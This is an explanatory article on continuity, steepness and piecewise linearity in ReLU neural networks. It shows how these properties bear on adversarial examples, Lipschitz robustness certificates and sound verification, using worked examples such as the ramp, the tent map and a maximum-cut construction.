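# Continuity and discontinuity in neural networks: what they mean for robustness and verification

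## What do continuous, steep and piecewise linear mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and usually returns a shorter list, such as one number for each kind of object that might be in the picture. Engineers want to use neural networks in self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance, so it matters how the output changes when sensor noise, dirt on a lens or deliberate tampering alters the input slightly.

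A function is continuous if small enough changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. Researchers have called neural networks discontinuous since at least 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al.) described the functions that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". Literally, the word means that a function's output jumps, but people also use it for functions that are very steep without jumping, and for classifiers whose answer switches from one class to another. These three cases call for different remedies and methods of proof.

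### From input to label

A network computes in layers. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write a single layer as

x_i = σ(W_i x_{i−1} + B_i).

Here x_{i−1} is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W_i is a grid of weights, and B_i is a list of constants called biases. Multiplying by the weights and adding the biases is an affine map, meaning that each result is a weighted sum of the incoming numbers plus a constant. The activation σ is a fixed function applied to each result separately. Without it, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer could not, because applying one affine map after another gives another affine map.

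Most work on proving properties of neural networks uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose a neuron (one entry in a layer) has weights 2 and −1 and bias −4. Inputs of 5 and 3 give 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, so the neuron outputs 3. Inputs of 3 and 5 give 6 − 5 − 4 = −3, so it outputs 0.

The last layer is often an affine map with no activation after it, as in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025). In a classifier, this layer outputs one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. If the scores are 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and −2 for ship, the label is "cat". The score margin is the highest score minus a competitor's score, so here it is 0.3 over dog and 6.1 over ship. In *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's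 Heel*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the gap between the top two scores to decide where to look for failures first, reasoning that a small change to the input can more easily reverse a narrow lead.

### Three functions of one variable

Most of the vocabulary fits on three functions of a single number x.

ReLU(x) is itself one of them. The step function is another: 0 when x is zero or negative, 1 when x is positive. (Some authors put the value at exactly zero at 1 instead. The choice affects one point, and the function jumps there either way.) The third is a steep ramp,

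ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 1), with k = 1,000,000.

When x is negative or zero, both terms are 0, so the ramp is 0. As x goes from zero to one millionth, the first term rises from 0 to 1 and the second stays at 0, so the ramp rises from 0 to 1. Beyond one millionth, the second term is kx − 1, and subtracting it from kx leaves exactly 1, so the ramp stays at 1.

This ramp is a standard device. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) builds it as a two-layer network with five nonzero constants: k twice, a bias of −1, and the output weights 1 and −1. *On the approximation of rough functions with deep neural networks* (2019) uses the same function, in slightly different notation, to approximate a step, which a ReLU network cannot reproduce exactly.

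ReLU has a kink at zero, meaning that its slope changes abruptly there, from 0 to 1, but its value does not. The step function has a jump at zero, where its value changes abruptly. A jump is a type of discontinuity. The ramp has two kinks but no jump, so it is continuous.

A function is piecewise linear if its inputs divide into finitely many regions and the function is affine on each one. It is piecewise constant if it has a single value on each region. With two inputs, one ReLU neuron splits the plane along a straight line, and several neurons in a layer cut it into polygons. A constant function is affine with all its weights zero, so the step function is also piecewise linear, despite its jump. This is why the word "continuous" is necessary in the theorem from *First-order conditions for the optimal control of learning-informed nonsmooth PDEs* (2022) that identifies ReLU networks with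 the continuous piecewise affine functions.

| Function | Regions and slopes | Kinks | Jumps | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | two: 0, 1 | at 0 | none | 1 |
| Step | two: 0, 0 | none | at 0 | none exists |
| Ramp | three: 0, 1,000,000, 0 | at 0 and 0.000001 | none | 1,000,000 |

### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

Feng and colleagues give the textbook definition of continuity. A function f is continuous at an input a if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is less than ε away from f(a) whenever x is less than δ away from a. In other words, however small a tolerance we set for the output, we can stay within it by keeping the input close enough to a. The function is continuous if this holds at every input.

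For ReLU, the input distance can equal the output tolerance, since the output never moves further than the input. For the ramp, the distance must be a million times smaller than the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.1 calls for a distance of one ten-millionth. The ramp is still continuous, because the definition only requires the distance to be greater than zero. At the jump of the step function, no distance works for a tolerance of 0.5, because every positive x, however small, gives an output of 1, while zero gives 0. The step function is continuous everywhere else. At x = 0.2, for example, a distance of 0.2 satisfies any tolerance.

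The last column of the table measures steepness. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) calls a function K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs, the distance between the outputs is at most K times the distance between the inputs. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes as a measure of worst-case sensitivity. The ramp's constant is a million only because of a stretch one millionth of a unit long. The ramp is flat from x = 0.1 to x = 1, so its local Lipschitz constant there, which counts only pairs of inputs inside that region, is zero.

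Steepness also has little to do with kinks. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped activation function with no kinks, and Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is 1/4. Multiplying its input by four million keeps the curve smooth but makes it as steep at its centre as the ramp.

When the input is a list of numbers, "distance" has to be defined. One common measure is the largest change to any single entry. Another is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image is brightened by 0.01, the change is 0.01 by the first measure and 0.28 by the second. A Lipschitz constant or a safe distance can't be interpreted without knowing which measure it uses.

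Continuity guarantees that some safe distance exists around each input, but not how large it is. If a function also has a known Lipschitz constant K, then changing any input by at most ε/K changes the output by at most ε. No single distance is safe for every continuous function. For example, with k set to ten billion, the ramp is still continuous, but it climbs from 0 to 1 within a tenth of a billionth, so an input change of one billionth isn't always harmless. For any smaller distance, a larger k has the same effect.

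Every function with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, but some continuous functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is an example. Moving the input from 0 to 0.0001 changes the output by 0.01, which is 100 times the input change. Moving it from 0 to 0.00000001 changes the output by 0.0001, which is 10,000 times the input change, and this ratio grows without limit as the input change shrinks.

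In practice, a steep enough ramp is hard to distinguish from a jump. Measurements at multiples of 0.001 would not separate the ramp from the step function, because the two differ only strictly between zero and one millionth. Their average gap over an interval of length one containing the climb is half a millionth, yet just to the right of zero the gap is almost 1. Papers on what networks can approximate often measure average error or exclude regions that are hard to approximate. For example, *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) matches a piecewise constant function with a continuous network everywhere except in a thin "trifling region" around the jumps. Ignoring this region is sensible when studying approximation, but someone worried about an adversary would want to check it first.

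### Robustness radius

The step from scores to label can turn a modest change in the scores into a complete change of answer. Take a classifier with two classes, A and B. Let the score for A be the ramp and the score for B be the constant 0.5. The label is A wherever the ramp is above one half, which means wherever x is greater than half a millionth. That point is the decision boundary, the place where the label changes. (With many inputs the boundary is generally a surface.)

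The robustness radius of an input is its distance to the nearest input with a different label. The radius is 0.2999995 at x = 0.3 and half a millionth at x = 0.000001, yet the score margin is exactly 0.5 at both points, so the margin alone does not determine the radius. The margin and the Lipschitz constant together give a lower bound on the radius. Here the margin can shrink by at most a million times the distance moved, so reducing it from 0.5 to zero takes a move of at least half a millionth. This bound equals the radius at x = 0.000001, but at x = 0.3 it is nearly useless because it is about 600,000 times smaller than the radius.

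Class stability is the average robustness radius over the data. If half the data points are at x = 0.3 and the other half are at x = −0.1, where the radius is 0.1000005, the class stability of this classifier is 0.2.

For a real image classifier, nobody can calculate the radius from a simple formula. Szegedy and colleagues posed the search for the closest image with a chosen wrong label as an optimisation problem, found it hard to solve exactly, and used an approximate search instead. Such a search gives an upper bound on the radius, because the radius can't be larger than the distance to any relabelled image it finds. A lower bound requires a proof that the label stays the same for every input within some distance.

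### Sound and complete verification

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. The user gives it the network, a set of inputs and a property that should hold for all of them. For local robustness, Ren and colleagues use the set of all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most a fixed amount. The property is that the original label still scores higher than every other class. The verifier then either proves the property or returns a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* also allows the answer "inconclusive", which many verifiers need in practice.

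*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two qualities by which people judge verifiers. A verifier is sound if every claim it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every claim that is true. Either quality is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "inconclusive" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete.

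The claim that the output is either 0 or 1 for every x between −1 and 1 is true of the step function but false of the ramp, whose output at half a millionth is 0.5. Suppose a program checks this claim by evaluating a function at the 2,001 multiples of a thousandth in that interval, and answers "proved" if it finds no exception. It will answer "proved" for both functions. That answer is wrong for the ramp, so the program is not sound. It is complete, though, because a true claim has no exceptions to find. Szász and colleagues make the same point about programs that search for misclassified inputs and report a pass if they find none.

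Settling the claim about the ramp requires reasoning about whole regions. The ramp has three, and it is affine on each, so its largest and smallest values on a region lie at the ends. On the middle region the output runs continuously from 0 to 1, so we can refute the claim without testing any point inside. This works because the ramp is piecewise linear, regardless of how steep it is.

### What is the question about?

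The question "is the network discontinuous?" can mean four things: whether the scores jump, whether the label jumps, whether the slope jumps (as ReLU's does at zero, although its value does not), or whether the program that actually runs is discontinuous. That program rounds its arithmetic, so it does not compute exactly the function on paper. For the little classifier with classes A and B, the scores do not jump, but the label and the slope of the score for A do. As for the program, we can't tell without specifying the machine.

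## Is the function a ReLU network computes continuous?

Yes, the scores of a ReLU network are a continuous function of its input, whatever its weights and number of layers. Feng and colleagues proved this, then based their search for fragile inputs on it. The proof needs only the definition of continuity.

ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers a and b. If both are negative, ReLU sends both to 0. If neither is negative, ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the distance stays the same. If only a is negative, the outputs are 0 and b, and the distance between them, b, is smaller than the original distance, b − a.

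Affine maps are continuous because scaling and addition preserve continuity. For c ≠ 0, c·f stays within ε of its old value if f stays within ε/|c| of its own. Similarly, f + g stays within ε if f and g each stay within ε/2. Both bounds hold within the smaller of the input distances that work for f and g separately. A weighted sum repeats these two operations, and adding a bias doesn't affect continuity because the bias is constant.

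The last step is to show that stacking continuous layers gives a continuous function. Suppose we want the second layer's output to change by less than ε. That layer is continuous, so this holds whenever its input changes by less than some δ₂ > 0. Its input is the first layer's output, and the first layer is also continuous, so that output changes by less than δ₂ whenever the first layer's input changes by less than some δ₁ > 0. With a hundred layers, we repeat this argument from the last layer back to the first and still get a distance greater than zero.

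This argument uses only the fact that ReLU is continuous, so it also covers sigmoid networks and many others. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) lists eight common piecewise constant and piecewise linear activations, and the argument works for all of them except the linear threshold unit, which is the step function.

### One affine map for each activation pattern

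ReLU networks have more structure than continuity. For a given input, each neuron is either on, meaning that its weighted sum plus bias is positive, or off. The full list of which neurons are on is the activation pattern. If we hold the pattern fixed, every neuron that is on passes its sum along unchanged and every neuron that is off outputs 0, so each layer becomes an affine map. Affine maps then collapse into one another. Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, give the rule: applying W₁x + b₁ and then W₂x + b₂ is the same as applying the single map

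(W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

Repeating this through all the layers gives one affine map for the whole network for each activation pattern. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N patterns, so it has finitely many such maps, and the function is piecewise linear.

The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that every activation region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs in the region stays inside it. In the first layer, a condition such as "neuron 1 is on" is a linear inequality in the input, so it divides the input space along a flat surface. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the second layer's sums are affine in the input, so their conditions are also linear inequalities. The same argument applies to each later layer.

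### A network with three hidden neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and one hidden layer:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1).

Neuron 1 switches between on and off at the line x = 0, neuron 2 at the line y = 0, and neuron 3 at the diagonal x + y = 1. Three neurons allow eight on/off patterns.

| Neurons on | Where | f(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| none | x < 0, y < 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x > 0, y < 0, x + y < 1 | x |
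| 2 | x < 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | y |
| 1, 2 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | x + y |
| 1, 3 | x > 0, y < 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − 2y |
| 2, 3 | x < 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − 2x − y |
| 1, 2, 3 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − y |
| 3 | nowhere | – |

The last pattern never occurs because two negative numbers can't add up to more than 1. That leaves seven regions. (At the corners (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. This is the "exclusive or" function, which, as Huchette and colleagues recall, a single layer of threshold units cannot represent.)

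We can now check that the formulas agree at the borders. The region where neurons 1 and 2 are on meets the region where all three are on along the diagonal x + y = 1. There, the first region's formula gives x + y = 1 and the second's gives 2 − (x + y) = 1. The region where neurons 1 and 3 are on meets the region where all three are on along y = 0, where both formulas give 2 − x. Four regions meet at (1, 0), where all four formulas give 1.

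The formulas agree on the diagonal because crossing it adds only the term −2(x + y − 1), neuron 3's contribution, which is zero exactly where the neuron switches. A ReLU neuron's contribution is always zero where it switches, so switching can change the slope but not the value. A threshold unit's contribution jumps between 0 and 1 where it switches.

In this example all seven formulas differ, but neighbouring activation regions can share a formula. If we set neuron 3's output weight to zero, the neuron still switches at the diagonal, but the function no longer bends there. There are still seven activation regions, but only four distinct linear pieces. Hanin and Rolnick say that the literature often confuses activation regions with linear regions, which are the connected areas left after removing every point where the slope jumps. There are never more linear regions than activation regions,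 and for most settings of the weights the two counts are close. Linear regions also need not be convex. For example, the network ReLU(x − ReLU(x − y)) is zero everywhere except where both inputs are positive, so its flat region is L-shaped.

### What jumps is the gradient

The gradient of f at a point is the list of its slopes, one for each input. In the example, the gradient jumps from (1, 1) just below the diagonal in the middle of the square to (−1, −1) just above it, and it does not exist on the diagonal itself. So the gradient of a ReLU network can be discontinuous even though the function is continuous.

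This matters because many methods use the gradient to predict the effect of a small change. At (0.49, 0.49), the output is 0.98 and the gradient is (1, 1). If we add 0.1 to both inputs, the gradient predicts that the output will rise by 0.2, to 1.18. It actually falls by 0.16, to 0.82.

For a smooth function, the error of such a first-order estimate starts out tiny and typically grows with the square of the distance. In a ReLU network, the estimate is exact up to the border of the region, but beyond it the error can grow in direct proportion to the extra distance. The gradient alone can't be used to predict this error, but the distance to the border can be calculated. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives it as the smallest value, over all neurons, of the absolute value of the neuron's weighted sum plus bias divided by the length of that sum's gradient.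 At (0.49, 0.49), neuron 3's sum is −0.02 and its gradient has length √2, so the border is about 0.014 away, a tenth of the length of the move above.

In trained networks, inputs lie close to the borders. Hanin and Rolnick trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and measured the distance from 10,000 random inputs to the nearest border. Throughout training, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. For 192 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 0.28, at least 35 times as far. The gradient at one image therefore describes the function exactly only in a very small neighbourhood, though the gradients across the border may be similar.

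Hanin and Rolnick suggest using the distance from an input to the border of its region as a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example (an input altered slightly so that the network mislabels it), because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to get different labels. I would not treat this as a guarantee, and neither do they, because an affine map can be steep enough for the label to change within a region.

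### Every continuous piecewise linear function is a ReLU network

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, prove the converse, that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed exactly by some ReLU network. They define these functions as having one linear formula on each of finitely many closed regions, meaning regions that include their borders. Neighbouring formulas must agree on a shared border, because both apply there, so the step function doesn't qualify.

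The proof relies on a theorem of Wang and Sun from 2005. Any continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each with a plus or a minus sign, and each term is the maximum of at most n + 1 affine functions. So it is enough to compute maxima. For two numbers,

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b),

and b itself can pass through a layer as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). For more numbers, we hold a knockout tournament, with one hidden layer per round. A tournament among n + 1 numbers takes log₂(n + 1) rounds, rounded up. For functions of 784 inputs that means ten hidden layers.

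Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that no ReLU network can compute the maximum with fewer hidden layers than the tournament. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) refuted this in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three. Their general bound reduces the ten layers to eight. As late as August 2026, Wang and Basu, in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, called it completely open whether some fixed number of layers is enough for every n, although nobody knew of a function that needs more than two.

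Two months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, showing that two hidden layers are enough to compute every continuous piecewise linear function of any number of inputs. One hidden layer is not enough, because the maximum of three numbers needs two. Their construction uses expressions such as max(ℓ, max(a₁, b₁) + max(a₂, b₂) + …), where each letter stands for a linear function. The first hidden layer computes the inner maxima and the second computes the outer one. A suitable weighted sum of these expressions equals the maximum of n numbers, except for a remainder made up of maxima of fewer numbers, which earlier steps of the construction have already handled.

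The paper is a preprint, but there are good reasons to believe it. It contains two different proofs, and its authors know of two other groups who proved the theorem at about the same time. An AI system also wrote a version of one proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the authors checked that the formal statements match the intended ones.

The price of using so few layers is width. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gives an explicit formula for the size of a two-hidden-layer network that computes the maximum of N numbers. For three numbers it needs 7 neurons and then 5. For ten numbers the formula gives 56 neurons in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, while the tournament manages with 31 neurons in four layers. Smaller two-layer networks may exist for the maximum, but no cleverness will remove the problem in general.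 Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, constructs, for each depth, a function that a network of modest width computes exactly but that a network with one layer fewer cannot even approximate well unless it is exponentially wide. These functions have Lipschitz constant 1, so steepness is not what makes them hard. (The lower bound on the approximation error does use inputs exponentially far from the origin, which limits what it tells us about practice.)

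The theorem also assumes that the weights can be any real numbers, or at least any fractions. It is false for integer weights. *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* (Cheng, 2026) shows that two hidden layers with integer weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers but not the maximum itself. Ordinary computer numbers are fractions whose denominators are powers of two. Brunck and colleagues cite a result by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert that a network with such weights needs at least log₃ n hidden layers, rounded up, to compute the maximum of n numbers, which is seven layers for 785 numbers.

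For safety, the converse matters more than the number of layers. Every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network, so if we know only that a network is a ReLU network, we know only that its function is continuous and piecewise linear. The Lipschitz constant must be finite, because the function has finitely many pieces and the steepest one sets the constant, but it can be arbitrarily large. No ReLU network can therefore equal the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. To learn how large a network's constant is, we have to look at the weights.

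### How many regions are there?

For one hidden layer there is an exact count. If m neurons cut an n-dimensional input space in general position, meaning with no coincidences such as parallel cuts, the number of activation regions is

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. With two inputs, two neurons give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions and three give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as in the table above. Sixty neurons give 1,831.

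Deeper networks can produce far more linear pieces with the same number of neurons, because the boundary where a later-layer neuron switches on or off bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary. It may also pass through the same area many times. Arora and colleagues construct functions of one variable for which k hidden layers of w neurons each produce w^k pieces, so the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.

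Typical networks come nowhere near this. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for random weights and under mild conditions, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(T · number of neurons)^n / n!

once there are at least as many neurons as inputs. T is a constant that depends on how the weights and biases are distributed, and the number of layers does not appear in the formula. Along a straight line the average number of regions is simply proportional to the number of neurons. The intuition is that a neuron creates a border only where its sum crosses zero, and a randomly chosen sum does not swing back and forth across zero many times. To get exponentially many regions, nearly every neuron would have to do that, which takes either very large slopes or very careful coordination between the weights.

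Training might supply that coordination, and the theorem doesn't rule this out, since T could grow, but it didn't happen in the experiments. On two-dimensional slices through the MNIST input space, the count began near half the square of the number of neurons, or about 1,800 for three layers of 20, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. It stayed comparable to its initial value even when Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to memorise random data. These are small networks on an easy task, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

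A network can still have too many regions to list, because the low counts are for lines and planes. When a network has N neurons and at least N inputs, the bound on the average number of regions is 2^N, the same as the worst case, and a single hidden layer in general position reaches it. With 784 inputs, 192 neurons in such a layer give 2^192 regions, a number with 58 digits. The typical count grows little with depth but greatly with the number of inputs, so verifiers avoid going through the regions one by one where they can.

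### The tent map

A very small network is enough to show how bad the worst case can be. On the interval from 0 to 1, let

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

From x = 0 to x = 1/2, only the first neuron is on, and T rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2. After that, the second neuron adds a slope of −4, so T falls with slope −2 and returns to 0 at x = 1, giving the graph the shape of a tent.

Applying T to its own output gives T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. The two tents consist of four pieces with slopes 4 and −4. Each further application of T doubles the number of pieces and doubles the slopes.

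| Times applied | Neurons | Pieces | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | ±2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | ±4 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | ±1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | ±1,048,576 |

Twenty applications give a network with 20 hidden layers of two neurons each. No weight exceeds 8 in absolute value, even after merging each layer's output weights with the next layer's input weights. By a theorem of Arora and colleagues, a network with a single hidden layer would need more than a million neurons to compute the same function.

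The ramp with slope a million was steep only on one tiny stretch, but the tent map applied 20 times is steep everywhere between 0 and 1, except at the corners where the slope changes sign. The gradient stays constant for less than one millionth of a unit before it reverses. The output is exactly 0 at every multiple of 1/1024, so a plot made from only those 1,025 points would show a flat line.

Training is unlikely to produce this by accident. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, due to Telgarsky, most of the teeth disappeared.

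Still, the function is continuous, by the same proof as every other ReLU network. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,048,576, slightly more than the ramp's.

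## If the function is continuous, why can a tiny change flip the answer?

A tiny change can flip the answer because a continuous function can be so steep that the distance an input can safely move is too small to matter. Szegedy and colleagues called networks "fairly discontinuous", but they had measured how far an image has to move before its label changes.

### How to find a perturbation

In their approximate search for the closest image with a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues minimised

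c·|r| + loss(x + r, l).

Here x is the original image and r is the change, which must keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The loss is a continuous measure of how far the network is from answering l, and c sets how heavily a large change is penalised. For each c, the attack uses a standard optimisation routine to follow the slopes downhill, and it searches over c for a small change that produces the label l. The attack relies on continuity, because on a function made of flat steps the slopes would be zero and would give no direction to move in.

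They succeeded on every image and every network they tried. They made AlexNet, a photo classifier from 2012, label a series of photographs "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

Their experiments on MNIST digits show that neither jumps nor kinks are to blame.

| Network | Training error | Typical pixel change needed |
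|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer, light penalty on large weights | 6.7% | 0.062 |
| No hidden layer, medium penalty | 10% | 0.10 |
| No hidden layer, heavy penalty | 21.2% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons | 0% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons | 0% | 0.065 |

None of these five networks has a kink or a jump in its scores, because a network with no hidden layer has affine scores and sigmoid networks are smooth. The first network is about as easy to fool as the last two. Penalising large weights makes the scores less steep, so it takes a larger change to flip the answer, but the error also rises.

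The scores are steep only in some directions. Changes of 0.058 in the right direction made the network with two layers of 100 neurons misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images.

If a continuous network gives an image a positive score margin, the margin stays positive within some distance of the image, so there are no adversarial examples within that distance. Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet dense, like the rational numbers, with one arbitrarily close to almost any image, therefore can't be literally true of such a network. Continuity also means that an adversarial example with a positive margin for its wrong label is surrounded by a small ball of inputs with the same wrong label. Adversarial examples therefore form solid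 pockets near the image, and random noise seldom lands in them.

### Do other networks make the same mistakes?

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the pockets were accidents of one training run, in which case a perturbation made for one network would have no special effect on another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, trained networks on each half, and tried the adversarial examples made for each set of networks on the other.

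The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on one half of the data fooled networks trained on the other half only 5% to 8% of the time. This was slightly more often than noise of the same size, which caused errors 2% to 3% of the time. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused errors less than 3% of the time.

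The weak transfer of the smallest changes is expected, because each one stops just past the first network's decision boundary. If the second network's boundary lies slightly further out, that network will still give the right answer. A larger change in the same direction crosses both boundaries. The two networks shared no training images, so their steep directions must partly reflect the task or the type of network.

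In another experiment, with different networks trained on the same images, the rates ranged from 2% to 87%. The highest rate was between two networks without hidden layers. These are all small networks on an easy task. Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results for convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

### The Lipschitz certificate

We can turn steepness into a guarantee. Suppose label A leads label B by a margin m at some input, and L is the Lipschitz constant of that margin. Moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d, so the margin at the new input is at least

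m − L·d.

This is positive as long as d is less than m/L. So if m is greater than L·ε, no change of size ε or smaller can put B ahead. With more than two classes, we calculate m/L for each competitor and take the smallest.

Often we instead know a constant L for the whole list of scores. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, argue that the leading score can fall by at most L·d and its rival can rise by at most L·d, which gives a radius of m/(2L). This is slightly pessimistic for straight-line distance, because the whole list moves by at most L·d, so the two scores can't both change by that much. The difference between them can change by at most √2·L·d, so Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the radius as m/(√2·L).

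Once L is known, computing the certificate takes very little computation, since running the network once gives the margin. The certificate guarantees that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if the network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate proves that it gives all nearby images the same wrong label.

Take a margin of 2. If L is 20, no change smaller than 0.1 can flip the label. For a real network, the simplest way to get a value for L is to bound each layer separately and multiply. A ReLU never increases distances, so a layer can't stretch a change by more than its weight matrix does. Szegedy and colleagues calculated such bounds for AlexNet's eight layers:

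2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4.

The product of the layers' constants is about 793,000, leaving out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have constants of their own. If L is 800,000, a margin of 2 guarantees a radius of only 0.0000025. Two different digital photographs differ by at least 1/255, or about 0.004, in some colour value, so this certificate covers no photograph except the original.

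A tiny certified radius does not prove that a network is fragile. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. A successful attack is evidence of steepness because it gives a lower bound. If the margin falls from m to zero over a distance d, then L is at least m/d. Brau and colleagues plot an example for ResNet-56, a standard image classifier. Near one photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, the network's margin drops from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the margin's Lipschitz constant is at least 146.

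### L means nothing without the margin

Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 1,000 also multiplies every score, the margin m and the Lipschitz constant L by 1,000. The labels, the ratio m/L and the robustness radius stay the same. Similarly, dividing the weights and biases of AlexNet's last layer by 800,000 would bring the product of its layer bounds below 1 without making the network any harder to fool.

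A large margin also doesn't show, by itself, that the boundary is far away. Brau and colleagues compare ResNet-56 with a classifier whose scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On the same photograph, the second classifier has a margin of only 0.34, one thirtieth of ResNet-56's, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.24. Its boundary is still more than three times as far away as ResNet-56's.

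### Why the product is loose

Multiplying the layer bounds often overestimates how much the network can stretch a change, because the direction one layer stretches most is often not the direction the next layer stretches most. Take a first layer that multiplies x by 10 and y by 0.1, followed by ReLU, and a second layer that multiplies the first result by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer can stretch a change tenfold, so the product of the bounds is 100. But the network computes (ReLU(x), ReLU(y)), whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

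The product can also overestimate the Lipschitz constant because it doesn't account for which neurons can be on together. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and its second layer adds the two ReLU outputs, which can stretch distances by another √2. The product is 2, twice the true constant, because the two neurons are never on at the same time.

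In a deep network, errors like these multiply, but they are not inevitable. For the tent map applied 20 times, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the 20 applications gives the exact Lipschitz constant of the whole composition.

Even the exact global Lipschitz constant can give a poor certificate where the function is locally flat, as with the ramp at x = 0.3. A local constant, which covers only inputs near the image, can give a better certificate.

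### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

For a ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant in straight-line distance is the length of the score's longest gradient across all activation regions. This is hard to compute because there may be exponentially many regions. There is probably no shortcut that works for every network, because some networks encode problems already known to be hard.

One such problem is maximum cut. Given some towns and the roads between them, divide the towns into two groups so that as many roads as possible run from one group to the other. For three towns joined in a triangle, the best division cuts two roads. Now build a network with one input for each road and one neuron for each town:

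f(a, b, c) = ReLU(a − c) + ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(c − b).

Each input appears in two neurons, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If both neurons are on, the two contributions to the slope cancel. If both are off, there is no contribution. If exactly one is on, the slope for that input is 1 or −1. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of roads between a town that is on and a town that is off. Its largest value is the maximum cut, so here the Lipschitz constant is √2. (The layer product gives 3.)

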